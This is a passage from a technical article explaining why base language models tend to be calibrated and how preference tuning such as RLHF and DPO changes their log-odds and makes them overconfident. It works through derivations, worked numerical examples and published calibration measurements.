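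Next, they consider adjustments that depend only on this confidence, c. Each adjustment adds a number τ(c) to the log-probability of every text in the largest group, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. This adds exactly τ(c) to the log-odds of the group against all other answers. If a model's answers at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a shift of −0.44 lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to 0.41 and the confidence from 0.70 to 0.60, which reduces the average loss on those questions by 0.023.

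Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. The reasoning is the same as for two tokens. Among questions with confidence c, a small upward shift in the log-odds changes the average loss at a rate of c minus the share answered correctly. If this difference is not zero, a small shift in one direction lowers the loss. If it is zero, the loss is already at its minimum, because it is a convex function of the shift. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, and a version of it covers models that are only close to calibrated.

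The remaining question is whether training can find these adjustments, which apply to whole answers, when the network produces one token at a time. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Paris" with a probability of 0.35, "The" with 0.50 and "Rome" with 0.15. After "The", it names Paris 70% of the time, so its total confidence in Paris is 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.70. To reduce this to 0.60 by the adjustment above, the network has to lower "Paris" to 0.30, raise "Rome" to 0.20, leave "The" at 0.50, and name Paris after "The" only 60% of the time. To work out these numbers, it has to estimate, before the first token, which answer is likely to follow each opening.

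The theory therefore requires the network to be able to forecast the probability that it will give each answer, but not to have the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such forecasts are available at every point in the text, a small extra circuit is enough to turn the old next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones. The full argument has three steps, and some are better supported than others.

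| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration by meaning is equivalent to local loss optimality for these adjustments | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no adjustment that is easy to learn and would lower the loss | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related claim |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the network can forecast its own answers | Proof only that they are easy to represent |

The argument depends mostly on the second link. This link is plausible because it is a much weaker assumption than that training finds the best possible model, but "easy to learn" has no precise definition in this setting. Strictly, the theory also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so large and varied that models behave as if this were true for ordinary question sets. They do not expect full calibration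 across all possible answers, because that would require the model to be optimal with respect to far too many adjustments.

### Tests on base models

According to the theory, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they use chain-of-thought, writing out their reasoning before answering. On a hard mathematics problem, the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written, so it is difficult to predict at the start.

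Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the weights that training sets). They used four sets of questions with free-text answers:

- GSM8K, word problems in school mathematics
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly harder, competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, general trivia
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its makers chose because GPT models found them hard

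Every prompt included five example questions, answered in the style the experiment called for: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, on the mathematics sets only, a chain of thought. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at T = 1, grouped them by answer, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. They grouped short mathematical answers by comparing the text and used another language model to group the rest. They measured calibration using SmoothECE with a fixed width of 0.05.

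Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. A model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model that gets most trivia questions wrong can still have low confidence in those answers. The similar results for phrases and sentences also fit the theory, because the wording should not matter if the model can forecast the meaning. Tuned models were often overconfident.

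With chain-of-thought, base models became badly calibrated on mathematics because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, although it often had only a weak lead. If 30 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes, the confidence is 0.6. If this happens on many questions, the answers given 60% confidence are right nearly every time. The result depends on the researchers' choice to score the most common answer, since voting across 50 samples removes many of the errors that a single chain would make.

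They also tested the forecasting condition. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights) to produce the model's own distribution of GSM8K answers directly from the question. This test needs no answer key because the adapter only has to match what the model would have answered. The model was well calibrated where the adapter matched its distribution closely. The adapter did badly, and calibration was poor, in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. But there are only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the bad ones involve chain-of-thought, which could also harm calibration in other ways. The smallest model's sentence answers are stronger evidence because they don't involve chain-of-thought, but they are only one case.

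The theory may also explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care mostly about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise. By then, simply reducing the classifier's confidence would lower that loss, so the classifier is no longer locally loss-optimal.

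### Trying to improve the probabilities

If pretraining leaves no easy gains, correcting a base model's probabilities afterwards should barely lower its loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on 45 public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. They ran each model on 96 web texts from an August 2026 crawl, which gave about 90,000 next-token predictions per model. They fitted each correction on one part of the texts, measured the change in loss on the other part, and swapped the two.

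The simplest correction applied the linear log-odds map to the most probable token and rescaled the other tokens' probabilities to fit. It lowered the loss by at most 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and slightly raised it for the largest Delphi model. More flexible corrections adjusted the whole distribution, for instance with a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, or with a small neural network that took all the probabilities as input. None lowered the loss by as much as 0.34%, and the larger gains came mainly from small models. The ECE for the most probable token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points in the Pythia and Qwen models.

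These results support the second link in the theory, at least for single tokens, and suggest that base models resemble model A more than model B. In small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, the neural-network correction closed less than 1% of the estimated gap between the model's loss and the irreducible loss.

Such tests can show that a model is miscalibrated, but not that the miscalibration is small. A correction recovers only the errors that its formula can express and that the fitting data reveal, so a gain of 0.1% is a lower bound on the effect of miscalibration. The corrections also used only the model's probabilities, not the text. If outcomes given a probability of 0.8 occurred less than 80% of the time in chemistry and more than 80% of the time in sport, the two errors could cancel, and the test would miss them.

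### Multiple choice and the wording of options

Earlier results on question answering were less encouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, on multiple-choice questions. They computed the probability of each option's full text, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one across the options. All three models had an ECE between 0.22 and 0.25 and were only about 30% accurate. Further training on question answering made them much more accurate, but most of the retrained T5's confidences were still close to 0 or 1.

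Part of the trouble is that scoring the text of an answer measures the probability of one wording, which can be low even when the model is almost certain of the idea. In one example, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing the options with letters and scoring only the letter, so that each answer was a single token with no competing paraphrases. They tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on several other question sets. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test that was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the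 prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that size had no effect on calibration in base models, which seems to conflict with the effect Kadavath and colleagues found. Nakkiran and colleagues gave every model five examples and measured its confidence in the meaning of an answer, while Kadavath and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters. Matching an answer to an arbitrary letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and small models may be worse at it. This could explain both results, though neither paper tests it directly.

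A minor change to the answer options upset the calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on many subjects, accuracy fell sharply and the probability of that option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and giving it 20 examples instead of five did not help. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare concrete answers, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is correct on its own. Good calibration on the first task evidently does not carry over to the second.

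### Calibrated to text, not to truth

In the formula for the loss, q is how often a token follows a given context in the training text. If 60% of the pages that discuss a popular myth repeat it as fact, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.6. That number correctly reflects how often the pages repeat the myth, but it isn't the probability that the myth is true. Base models do well on trivia, presumably because most of what people write about such facts agrees with the answer key.

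TruthfulQA is a set of questions about common misconceptions, so a model calibrated to what people write could be miscalibrated about what is true. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory would not predict calibration on it. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the options, possibly because lettered options make the text look like an exam, where the correct letter usually comes next. An open question may instead lead to whatever people commonly say. If so, the format of a question partly determines which frequencies the model's probabilities reflect.

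A model's probabilities can also be wrong when the text itself states the odds. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models sentences in which someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability that the next word is "red" should be about 50%. GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model, gave it 99.7%. Other tuned models tended to choose a colour by its position in the sentence, first or second, regardless of the numbers.

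The evidence on base models is harder to interpret. Lovering and colleagues tested eight base models on the marble problems, and the models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30% to 54%. The rest went to other tokens, some of which may have been reasonable continuations. When asked for a random whole number from a short range, the base models gave valid numbers 82% to 96% of the probability and spread it fairly evenly. Their average distance from the correct distribution was 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.38 for always choosing the same valid number. The tuned versions of the same models scored 0.22 to 0.71.

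In the marble problems and similar word problems, base models were less well calibrated when one of the two numbers was much more common in ordinary text than the other. This weakness seems to come from the training text. The rank correlation between the difference in frequency and the calibration error was between 0.46 and 0.71.

This is consistent with the argument from local loss optimality, which concerns averages over many contexts. A model can assign 99.7% to a draw from a bag of marbles when the correct probability is 50.2% and still be calibrated across all its 99.7% predictions, provided such bags are rare. Only a perfect predictor gives the correct probability for every bag, which is a stronger condition than calibration.

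Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that we should expect a calibrated base model to state falsehoods. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. Even a highly capable model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. But a model calibrated to text produces sentences that give birthdays about as often as people write them, including for people whose birthdays are missing from its training text.

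How often it will be wrong depends on how many such facts are missing. Kalai and Vempala use a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. In a later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and three co-authors give an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They justify assuming calibration much as Nakkiran and colleagues do, by arguing that if the model were miscalibrated, a simple rescaling of its probabilities would reduce the loss.

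The argument does not apply to every system. A system that looked up birthdays in a table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would be a poor model of the text that people write. The false statements also need not come with high confidence. A base model with no information about someone's birthday could spread its probability evenly over all 365 days, at about 0.3% each. Any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong, but its probabilities would be calibrated, and a second sample would probably give a different date.

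## How preference tuning changes log-odds

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, while preference tuning moves them towards answers that score well. No part of the tuning objective rewards a match between confidence and accuracy. For an ideal training run, simple algebra gives the exact size of the change, which is easiest to read in log-odds.

### Reward with a penalty

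RLHF maximises the average score r(y) that the reward model gives to the language model's complete answers y, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the same language model before this stage of training. The reference is usually an SFT model, but for simplicity suppose that it is a base model. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p_base(y))

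where both sums run over all possible answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

To find the best p, write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and move it inside the second logarithm. The objective becomes

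−β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / (p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The products p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, but dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, p*. The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only if p and p* are identical. The best possible policy (the distribution from which the model draws its answers) is therefore

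p_tuned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text. It cancels in the ratio of two answers, just as the softmax denominator does:

ln(p_tuned(y_1) / p_tuned(y_2)) = ln(p_base(y_1) / p_base(y_2)) + (r(y_1) − r(y_2)) / β

In words, tuned log-odds = base log-odds + (reward gap)/β. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing.

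In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation to show that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds whatever the value of β. If two correct solutions both score 1 and the base model writes one of them 15 times as often as the other, so does the tuned model. It also follows that a less likely answer overtakes a more likely one only if its advantage in reward exceeds β times the log-odds against it. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two good answers. The more likely answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the equation, the crossover is at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132, and in the simulation the higher-reward answer did become the more likely one between β = 0.15 and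 β = 0.10.

When β is small, even a small reward gap changes the log-odds a lot. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 100 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 10^43.

### Whole answers and single tokens

The reward applies to a complete answer, so the equation gives the log-odds between two tokens only when each token is a complete answer, such as "A" or "B" in a multiple-choice test. For the first token of a longer answer, the change depends on all the ways the answer could continue.

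The base model from the earlier example begins its answer about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.35), "The" (0.50) or "Rome" (0.15), and names Paris 70% of the time after "The". Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, with β = 0.1. Tuning then raises the log-odds of "Paris" over "The" by only 0.36, which leaves each token with a probability of about 0.5. The rise is small because tuning also changes what comes after "The". The tuned model almost always goes on to name Paris, so opening with "The" loses almost no reward. Applying the equation to the base model's average rewards, 1 after "Paris" and 0.7 after "The", would wrongly predict a rise of 3, which is the gap of 0.3 divided by β.

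The equation does hold in this example when answers are grouped by meaning. The base model names Paris with a total probability of 0.70, which is log-odds of 0.85. Every wording that names Paris gains the same 10 in log-odds over every wording that names Rome, so the log-odds for Paris rise to 10.85, a probability of 0.99998. If raters preferred some wordings to others, the answers within a group would have different rewards, and no single number would describe the change.

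### The chance of saying an answer

Suppose a model must choose between two answers on a large set of questions. The base model assigns probability 0.6 to the first answer and 0.4 to the second, and it is calibrated, so the first answer is right 60% of the time. The model cannot distinguish the questions where the first answer is right from those where it is wrong. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected rewards are 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second.

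If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward rises linearly with p, the probability of giving the first answer, so without a penalty the best policy is to give that answer every time. This policy is right on 60% of the questions, whereas sampling at the base model's probabilities is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The pretraining loss is lowest at p = 0.6 because it depends on the probability the model gave to what actually came next, while the reward depends only on the answer the model wrote.

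*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. It attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to maximising expected reward rather than to poor exploration, and says that the KL penalty counteracts the collapse but developers have to tune it carefully. The next table shows the penalty's effect in the example.

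| β | Added to log-odds | Probability of the first answer | Right when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 0.60 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 52.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.92 | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.99 | 59.8% |
| No penalty | no limit | 1.00 | 60.0% |

At β = 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0.41 to 2.41 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.92, although the first answer is still right only 60% of the time. The model has not lost any knowledge about these questions, and its answers are right more often than before, but it would seem badly overconfident to anyone who read 0.92 as a confidence.

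The chance that a tuned model says "yes" is therefore not the chance that "yes" is true. A person who thinks rain is 60% likely, and who may only say "rain" or "no rain", will sensibly say "rain" every time without being certain of it. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar example to explain why developers tune models. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) likewise suggests that RLHF may harm calibration because the objective encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer occurs.

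The model can reach this accuracy without losing calibration. Greedy decoding from the base model also gives the first answer every time and is right on 60% of the questions, but it leaves that answer's probability at 0.6. The conflict arises because training scores sampled answers, so the choice of the better answer is built into the probabilities instead of being made in a separate step afterwards.

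The amount of information lost depends on the penalty. With β = 0.1, the tuned probability still increases with the base probability, so in the ideal case questions keep their order and AUROC would not change. Someone who knew β and the reward rule could calculate the original 0.6. Without a penalty, base probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, so the output probabilities no longer distinguish a guess from a well-known fact, though the information may still exist elsewhere in the network.

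### When raters prefer typical text

The reward may also contain something other than the quality of the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research on how people come to like what they see often and how easily processed statements seem more truthful. As a measure of typicality they use the base model's own log-probability, and they write the reward as

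r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_base(y)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In log-odds,

tuned log-odds = γ × base log-odds + (gap in true reward)/β

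If two answers are equally useful, the last term is zero and tuning multiplies their log-odds by γ. With γ = 2.5, which corresponds to α = 0.15 and β = 0.1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.996. Tuning then favours whichever answer was already more likely under the base model. A popular myth with a base-model probability of 0.6 would also rise to 0.73 if raters could not tell that it was false.

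To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set whose raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured each response's typicality by its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of getting the higher score was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave smaller estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

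A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference data sets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and data set. This is weaker evidence because the test does not hold quality constant, and a base model may give a better response a higher probability because it is better. The labels in one data set also came from GPT-4 instead of people. Even the HelpSteer pairs match only on correctness, so typical text may still be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably reward that.

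The estimates also don't show how large γ is. Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, whereas γ applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the whole-answer difference is 100 times the average difference, so the matching α is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the formula then gives a γ of only 1.06, compared with 6.7 if α is not converted. The units agree for a one-token answer, but the HelpSteer responses were much longer, and raters may judge the letter "B" quite differently from a paragraph. The experiment supports a positive α and therefore a γ above 1, but not any particular value for question answering.

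More preference data would not remove the effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that even a reward model that predicted raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce their bias. Changing the reward could remove the effect. GX-Chen and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a constant minus β ln p_base(y) for answers above a chosen quality threshold. This amounts to setting α to −β, which makes γ zero, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely.

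### Shift and stretch

A reward gap adds to the log-odds, while typicality bias multiplies them by a factor γ. Temperature divides all pairwise log-odds by T, so setting T = γ reverses this multiplication and restores the original distribution exactly, for any number of one-token answers.

Adding a constant to the log-odds has a different effect from stretching them. Suppose raters slightly prefer agreement, and tuning adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" over "no" on every question. The table compares this shift with a stretch by a factor of 2.5.

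| Base probability of "yes" | After a shift of 2 | Shift, then T = 2.5 | After a stretch of 2.5 | Stretch, then T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

No temperature can reverse the shift, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. The shift moved the probability of "yes" from 0.40 to 0.83, and any T leaves it above 0.5. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would reverse the shift if it was the same on every question. The linear log-odds map undoes a stretch by γ with a slope of 1/γ, and a shift of s with an intercept of −s. If tuning first stretches and then shifts, the slope is 1/γ and the intercept is −s/γ.

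Rewards for correctness produce a third pattern, in which the size and direction of the shift vary with the question. If a calibrated base model assigns probability q to one of two answers, and the expected reward is again the chance of being right, the reward gap between the answers is 2q − 1. At β = 0.1, tuning has the following effect:

| Base probability q | Base log-odds | Added | Tuned log-odds | Tuned probability | After T = 5 |
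|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 2.41 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 4.85 | 0.992 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 8.0 | 10.20 | 0.99996 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9.8 | 14.40 | 0.9999994 | 0.95 |

Tuning adds to the log-odds of whichever answer the base model already favours, so across questions the effect looks much like multiplying the log-odds. The multiplier is about six near q = 0.5. Towards the extremes, the added amount levels off at 1/β, or 10, and the multiplier falls to about three at q = 0.99. A temperature of 5 therefore corrects most of the miscalibration but leaves the model slightly overconfident at q = 0.6 and underconfident at q = 0.99.

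So the success of a temperature correction does not show which mechanism was at work. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of one RLHF model across several tests. Typicality bias would explain this, but so would rewards for correctness, if the log-odds on the test questions were not too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

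Even if tuning only stretches the log-odds, temperature can reverse it exactly only for one-token answers. Suppose the base model starts with token X or token Y at 0.5 each, X leads to a single possible answer, and Y leads to ten equally likely ones. Each Y answer is then a tenth as likely as the X answer, so stretching the log-odds between whole answers by a factor of 2 changes the first-token probabilities to 0.91 for X and 0.09 for Y. Applying T = 2 to those tokens lowers X only to 0.76, still above the original 0.5.

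### Tuning on preference pairs directly

DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers answer y_1 to answer y_2 are r(y_1) − r(y_2). Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the optimum for the reward instead of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(p_tuned(y) / p_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Here p_ref is the probability under the reference model. In the difference between two rewards, the Z terms cancel, which leaves only probabilities that a computer can calculate. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the DPO loss is

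−ln σ(β × [ln(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − ln(p(l) / p_ref(l))])

where σ is the logistic function. Rearranging the terms in the square brackets gives

ln(p(w) / p(l)) − ln(p_ref(w) / p_ref(l))

which is the log-odds of w over l now, minus the same log-odds before tuning. The loss for a pair depends on the model only through this change.

If 60% of raters prefer w, the loss is lowest when β times the change in log-odds equals the log-odds of 0.6, which is 0.405. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues use, the log-odds must rise by 4.05, which multiplies the odds by 58. At β = 0.5, their setting for summarising Reddit posts, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. Many data sets contain only one judgment per pair. The loss on such a pair has no minimum because it keeps falling as the log-odds grow, so only other training pairs and the decision to stop training limit the change.

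The loss also does not determine the individual probabilities of w and l. In the next table, a reference model gives w twice the probability of l, and tuning raises the odds to 20 to 1 in two different ways.

| | Preferred answer w | Rejected answer l | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Tuned model 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Tuned model 2 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.9895 |

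Both tuned models have a loss of 0.585 at β = 0.1, down from 0.693. But w has become 20 times as likely in the first model and half as likely in the second, where the probability has moved to answers that no rater compared. In theory, enough comparisons would determine every probability, because the probabilities follow from the log-odds between all possible answers, but real data sets compare only a handful of answers per prompt. In SFT, the loss on an example is the negative log-probability of its answer, so two models with the same loss on that example must give the answer the same probability.

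The reference model and the logistic function still restrain the training. Each step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, with a weight that shrinks once the pair is in the right order. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weight, it filled its summaries of the Reddit posts with the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

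These equations describe a run that reaches its optimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Suppose training has no penalty, and each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After n steps, the log-odds between two answers have moved by nη times their reward gap. This is exactly the optimum for β = 1/(nη), so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. A run with a penalty can also stop early. If the two-answer example with β = 0.1 stopped halfway to its final log-odds, the probability would be 0.80 instead of 0.92. The reported β alone is therefore not enough to predict the change in log-odds.

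Common RL methods also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has changed by a certain ratio within one update, often about 20%, changing it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Clipping mainly slows the change in log-odds, so it matters most in short runs. Sampling has a more lasting effect, because an answer that the model never produces during training receives no reward, however good it is. The log-odds of that answer change only through what the model learns from other answers.

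The optimum divides the reward by β, so a β below 1 magnifies any errors in the reward too. If a reward model in the two-answer example underrated the first answer by 0.25, the gap would change from 0.2 to −0.05. Tuning at β = 0.1 would then lower the log-odds from 0.41 to −0.09, and the tuned model would slightly favour the worse answer. Such errors become more likely as training moves the model away from the text that raters saw. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward scores predicted human preferences, but relies on those predictions only within the range of scores that its calibration tests covered. It recommends updating the reward model as the language model improves.

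The result also depends on the form of the penalty. The divergence in the objective above averages over the tuned model's answers, but some methods average over the reference model's answers instead. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a popular RL method, may have done so by accident. With this penalty, the optimum is β × p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-answer example at β = 0.1, the first answer ends with a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.92. The change in log-odds now depends on Λ, and therefore on every other answer, so the rule of adding (reward gap)/β no longer holds.

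The reference model is usually an SFT model rather than a base model, so the equations describe changes from log-odds that may already differ from the base model's. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically that SFT on a limited number of examples can leave a model less varied or more varied than the people it imitates. They also cite earlier research in which some model families lost most of their variety during SFT and others during DPO. With an SFT model as the reference, typicality bias no longer produces an exact stretch. If raters' sense of what is typical follows the base model while the penalty refers to the SFT model, tuning adds α/β times the base model's log-odds to those of the SFT model. A single temperature can reverse this only if the two sets of log-odds are proportional.

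## Calibration measured before and after preference tuning

Researchers noticed early that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues added a quick experiment on a tuned model to their work on base models. The model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, was badly calibrated on three sets of questions. The temperature of 2.5 from the previous section largely fixed the problem on all three sets, which suggests that tuning had made the pairwise log-odds about 2.5 times too large. If the tuned model gave one of two answers a probability of 0.99, for example, the corrected value would be 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models had also scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

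A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) published a better-known measurement, with two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU questions. GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after tuning with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams.

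The tuned model's error of 0.074 is more serious than it looks because OpenAI scored all four options of each question. This gives an overconfident model roughly half the ECE it would have if only its chosen answer were scored. A model that put all its probability on one letter would have a four-option ECE of half its error rate. At GPT-4's 86.4% accuracy on the full MMLU, that would be 0.068. Unless the subset was much harder than the full set, the tuned model was about as miscalibrated as overconfidence could make it.

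### Six models, with and without the chat template

Developers usually tune a model on text formatted as a conversation, with a chat template that marks the user's words and the assistant's. The early tests could not separate the effects of this format from those of the training. To do so, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template.

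| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
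| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat template added another 0.027, so tuning accounts for about five sixths of the rise. The template may matter because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The average Brier score also got worse, by 0.065 with tuning and 0.015 with the template, even though accuracy rose at both steps.

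The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, but they look like top-answer errors. Gemma 3 4B is right about 58% of the time, so overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 0.21 if all four options were scored. The table lists 0.421, almost exactly the model's error rate, which is the limit when only the top answer is scored. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, scored only the top answer on multiple-choice questions and got 0.238 for the tuned Gemma 3 27B, close to the 0.245 above. If this reading is right, the table's values should be roughly halved before they are compared with GPT-4's 0.074.

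In each family, the larger tuned model has the lower ECE, but it also makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the highest ECE it can have. Its lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that scale protects calibration. With the chat template, ECE as a share of the error rate is 54% for the smaller Llama model and 53% for the larger one, 89% and 82% for Qwen3, and about 100% and 96% for Gemma 3. The family, and presumably its developer's tuning recipe, seems to matter much more than the number of parameters.

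The test probably had only about 285 questions, because 15 of the 18 accuracies in the paper's results are whole multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, chance alone can produce an ECE of around 0.05, but not values of 0.24 or 0.42. Most of the base models may therefore be better calibrated than they appear, and the smaller rises for the Llama models are uncertain.

### Confident errors on factual questions

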